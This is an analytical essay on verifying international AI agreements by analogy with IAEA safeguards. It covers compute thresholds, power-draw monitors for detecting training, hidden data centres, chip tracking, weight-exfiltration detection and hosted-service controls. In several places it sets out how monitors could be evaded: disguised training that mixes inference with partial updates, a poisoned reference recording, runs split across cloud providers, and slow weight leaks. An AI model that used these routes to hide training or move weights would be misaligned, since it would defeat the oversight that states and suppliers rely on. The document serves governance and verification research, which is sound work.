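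Newer chips make the run much smaller. Nvidia lists a top training speed for its current Rubin chip of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. It fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts each. The figures below assume that Rubin chips also reach 40% of their top speed, and that separate sites lose no time exchanging data:

| Chip and number format | 90 days at one site | One year at one site | 90 days at five sites |
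|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 7,900 chips, 11 MW | 6,400 chips and 9 MW at each |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 8,000 chips, 20 MW | 2,000 chips, 5 MW | 1,600 chips and 4 MW at each |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1,800 chips, 4.6 MW | 450 chips, 1.1 MW | 370 chips and 0.9 MW at each |

The 1,800 Rubin chips fit in 26 racks. Developers may not reach 40% efficiency with 8-bit numbers, but even at half that, the 90-day run would draw only about 9 megawatts.

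### A quantity and a deadline

Besides significant quantities, the IAEA uses a detection time, which is how long inspectors have to notice that a state has diverted material. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, it should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA puts that conversion time at three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20%, so occasional visits can be enough.

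An AI agreement could use 10²⁶ operations as its quantity and the time a training run of that size takes as its deadline. The deadline would be very short for a state that already had a large data centre for lawful work. A 100-megawatt site full of Rubin chips could switch from serving customers to training and finish the run in about four days with 8-bit numbers, or 18 days with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia is supplying 27,500 Rubin chips for a national AI project in Japan, enough to finish the run in six days.

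Monthly visits would therefore come too late to stop such a run. Only continuous monitoring could catch it in time. Inspectors could still prove a breach afterwards, and the supplier could cut off chips or services in response, but by then the state could have copied the finished model to another country.

### No training above the limit

The simplest check on a small site is to count its chips. A site with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors would hardly need to know what it was running. At larger sites, inspectors have to distinguish training a model from running a finished one (inference).

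Training an AI model and running it use the same chips, but in different patterns. In a large training run, thousands of chips together repeat a cycle of computing, exchanging results and updating the model, often about once a second. This cycle is detectable in the electricity supply, which an inspector can measure without relying on the operator's software.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it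 on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but it detected the hardest one, which mixed inference with updates to a small part of the model, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule for recognising the update step raised this to at least 98%.

Such a classifier may still miss a disguise its designers did not anticipate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoided this problem by training a monitor only on permitted work. On one H200 GPU, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

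The monitor's weak point is its reference recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without showing a fault. Inspectors can test the monitor by checking whether it detects known training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every such failure.

Both studies used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters. Scaling up may be easier than these small tests suggest, because a large run has to use many chips. Suppose a site with 40,000 Rubin chips hides a run on 1,800 of them. If inspectors put probes on 64 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,800. The operator must not know which chips the inspectors have chosen, or it will train on the others.

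A meter on a site's main power line would need much less access. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They also tried eight disguises. The best hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests with this disguise, the operator needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. At that rate, the four-day run would take eight to fifteen days, which would give inspectors more time to find it.

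These results look promising, but nobody can rely on them until someone repeats them at a real data centre. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also cause false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. That is surely right about a site's total consumption, but the probe experiments show that much finer readings can tell them apart, at least on one chip.

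The agreement would also limit the amount of training, which is harder to measure than whether training is happening. A lawful run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations looks just like an unlawful one until the unlawful one crosses the limit. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured A100 chips and found that an operator could hide a lot of computing if inspectors had only energy readings, because the operator can change how much energy each operation takes. The operator could hide considerably less if inspectors could rerun the declared work under known conditions.

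Inspectors would need reliable records to know what to rerun. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that computes a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the data itself. Inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and a secure facility checks the matching data without showing it to them. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

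1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The gateway exists only as a design, though its designers expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months at most. The gateway would make it much harder to get the results of secret training out of the site over the network, but it would not directly prevent the training.

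Researchers differ somewhat on how soon a system for verifying AI agreements could be ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The three technical methods will probably remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*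 (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

Practical testing is still small-scale. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first installation of two servers with eight H100s each. An independent team will try to defeat the checks, and the results will be published whether or not it succeeds. This is a sensible start, but the testbed has only 16 chips, and a forbidden run would use thousands.

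Inspectors might notice a forbidden run within seconds or days if the site has working sensors. Without them, a state could present the run as ordinary service to customers and finish before anyone suspected it. Other governments might then learn of it only from a whistleblower or from the finished model.

### A full declaration of large computing sites

Sensors only help at sites that inspectors know about. Inspectors would check whether a state's list of sites is complete by comparing it with chip sales, building permits, electricity records and satellite images, much as the IAEA compares states' declarations with other information.

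Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts, can mostly be found if nobody is trying to hide them. A site that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd beside a fairly small building. They cite a test in which a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

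Electricity records have a similar limit, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The 10-megawatt threshold offers less protection than it did with older chips. A site just below it could hold almost 4,000 Rubin chips, which could finish the 10²⁶ run in about six weeks with 8-bit numbers. A government could also build a larger site and disguise it. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be hard to hide.

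More exotic hiding places are probably less of a worry. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding data centers underwater is possible in principle but much harder than the alternatives, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Other states could also watch the ships that lay the power cables and the few companies that make the pressure vessels.

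Tracking the chips is a better approach than searching for buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make their high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An inspectorate could record each chip at the factory, follow it to a declared site and later count the chips there to see whether any were missing. Scher and Thiergart note that such physical inspections could begin immediately where states grant access. Chips that transmit their location could eventually reduce the number of visits.

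Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that would still leave around a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would be enough for about 30 forbidden training runs at once. But they are presumably scattered among many owners, and chips in different places are much less useful for training.

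A declaration is easier to check in a single recipient state than worldwide. American companies know what they have shipped to the UAE, for example, so inspectors could start from the sales records. Inspectors would have more trouble with smuggled chips, Chinese chips and chips bought before the agreement. A small site that used only such chips might go unnoticed for years.

Inspectors would also have no equivalent of environmental sampling, one of the IAEA's best tools. Particles in a Seoul laboratory revealed a plutonium experiment 15 years after it took place, but training a model leaves no such residue. Once a state has removed the chips and deleted the records, inspectors would have to rely on witnesses, invoices or the model itself.

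### No passing on of model weights

Stolen plutonium shows up as a shortfall in a plant's accounts, but copying an AI model's weights removes nothing, so inspectors have to catch the copying as it happens or recognise the copy in use elsewhere. Copying a one-terabyte model takes 80 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second.

Most research on this problem concerns an attacker who has taken over a server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. The model's owner can rerun requests on a trusted machine and look for suspicious differences. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculate that such checks could increase the time needed to leak a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. A better model may well have replaced it by then.

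Very slow leaks are harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a monitor on four models. It caught a less informed attacker after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. In tests of 250 answers, it missed some better-informed attackers, who leaked up to about 0.03 bits per token (a word or part of one). At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a password would take very few.

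The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, suggests tolerating small leaks because this makes the defences much cheaper. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, at 5 kilobits a second it would take more than three years to leak a model with 70 billion parameters, and about 50 years to leak a one-terabyte model.

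These defences would be useful for a sealed installation that the supplier runs on the recipient's territory, as long as guards also control who and what goes in and out. They would help much less if the recipient runs the site and has its own copy of the weights. An official could carry the weights out on a portable drive, and another country could be using the model the same day. The supplier might notice months later that a foreign AI service gave answers much like its own model's, or it might never find out.

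### Use only through a hosted service

If the supplier runs the model in its own data centre, it can check its logs to see which accounts used the model, how much and, if the contract allows, what for. The recipient can still lend its access to someone else or collect answers to train an imitation model. The supplier might notice a sudden surge of requests within hours, but a recipient that spread its requests over time and across many accounts could probably continue for months.

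Renting computing power is harder to supervise than renting a finished model because the customer decides what to run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's use as

peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips,

and report the totals to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. This is practical, since the companies already keep most of these figures for billing. But a customer could begin a 90-day run just after one report and finish three months before the next. It could also divide the run among several companies. If it rented 1,800 Rubin chips from ten companies, each would see only 180. The proposal recognises this weakness and recommends that the companies share information. An alert as soon as a customer's combined use passed a set level would be more useful than a report every six months.

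If the model runs on a local installation, inspectors also need proof that it is the agreed one. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on AI verification, considered this feasible with current methods. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's answers so that others can tell where they came from. This would also let recipients check that the supplier had not quietly replaced the model they paid for. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI, describes a broader system that could be added to existing data centres, partly to confirm that a site runs only approved models.

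No inspector could confirm that a government uses only the hosted model, because any ministry can download an open-weight model and run it on a single server. A supplier would do better not to ask for exclusive use, since officials might break such a promise without knowing about it.

### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

A significant quantity of plutonium stays much the same from year to year, but a compute limit would have to fall as methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals, which would set the strict limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. A 90-day run of 10²⁴ operations needs 320 H100s, or 18 Rubin chips using 8-bit numbers. Those 18 chips fill a quarter of one rack, and no inspectorate could find every installation that small in a country. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the limit falls, while monitoring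 known sites and tracking new chips should hold up better.

Whether this defeats the promise depends on what the promise is for. If the supplier wants to keep the most capable models inside a joint project, it can accept that others will later match its older models, because better methods also help the project move ahead. If it wants to prevent a particular danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, a lead of a year or two only delays that danger.

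Developers also improve models substantially after initial training, often with far fewer operations. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference, so the process may be hard to recognise as training from its power use. Gargiulo and Kulp tested three kinds of training, but not reinforcement learning. One of the proposals sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for this later training, but a state could reach that in 90 days with 32 H100s.

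The many lawful uses of chips create a different problem. Cankaya and colleagues describe computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material. A data centre's existence does not prove a breach, so inspectors would have to examine the work done there, which may include medical records, company secrets or military plans. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that the evidence inspectors need is often mixed with secrets a state wants to protect. Digital fingerprints and secure facilities might separate the two, but the state would have to trust equipment that it had good reason to fear could be used for spying.

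The same article argues that some arms control agreements depend on rough equality between the parties, and that an AI race might leave one side permanently ahead. That risk is a serious obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China. It matters less for a supplier and a recipient, which are unequal from the start and trade access for restraint.

In some respects AI would be easier to verify than nuclear technology. No state today could secretly build a factory for the most advanced AI chips, whereas many countries have uranium and Pakistan built centrifuges from stolen designs. Chips also become outdated, so a recipient that wants to keep up has to return to its supplier every few years. Sensors can raise an alarm within seconds, while the IAEA may wait weeks for a laboratory to analyse a sample. Inspectors can also rerun a computation and compare the results, which they can't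 do with a state's nuclear history.

### Which checks are ready?

| Promise | Checkable now | Checkable with development | Resting on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training above the limit | Whether a declared site has enough chips for a forbidden run | Whether a large declared site is training, and how much | Training at hidden sites, and much of the improvement after initial training |
| Full declaration of large sites | Most undisguised sites above 10 megawatts, and chips with good sales records | The movement of every new chip from factory to site | Small hidden sites, smuggled chips and older stock |
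| No transfer of weights | Very little once the recipient has a copy | Leaks from sealed sites that the supplier or inspectors control | Copies made at a site that the recipient runs |
| Use only through a hosted service | Which accounts use the supplier's model, and how much | Which model a local installation runs, and a customer's total use across cloud companies | Whether the recipient also uses other models |

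The "now" column assumes that the recipient lets inspectors in and that an inspectorate exists to send them. No international body currently does this work for AI, so under the first agreements the supplier's own officials would probably have to gather the evidence. IAEA inspectors gather most of the evidence on whether the UAE is keeping to its enrichment ban.
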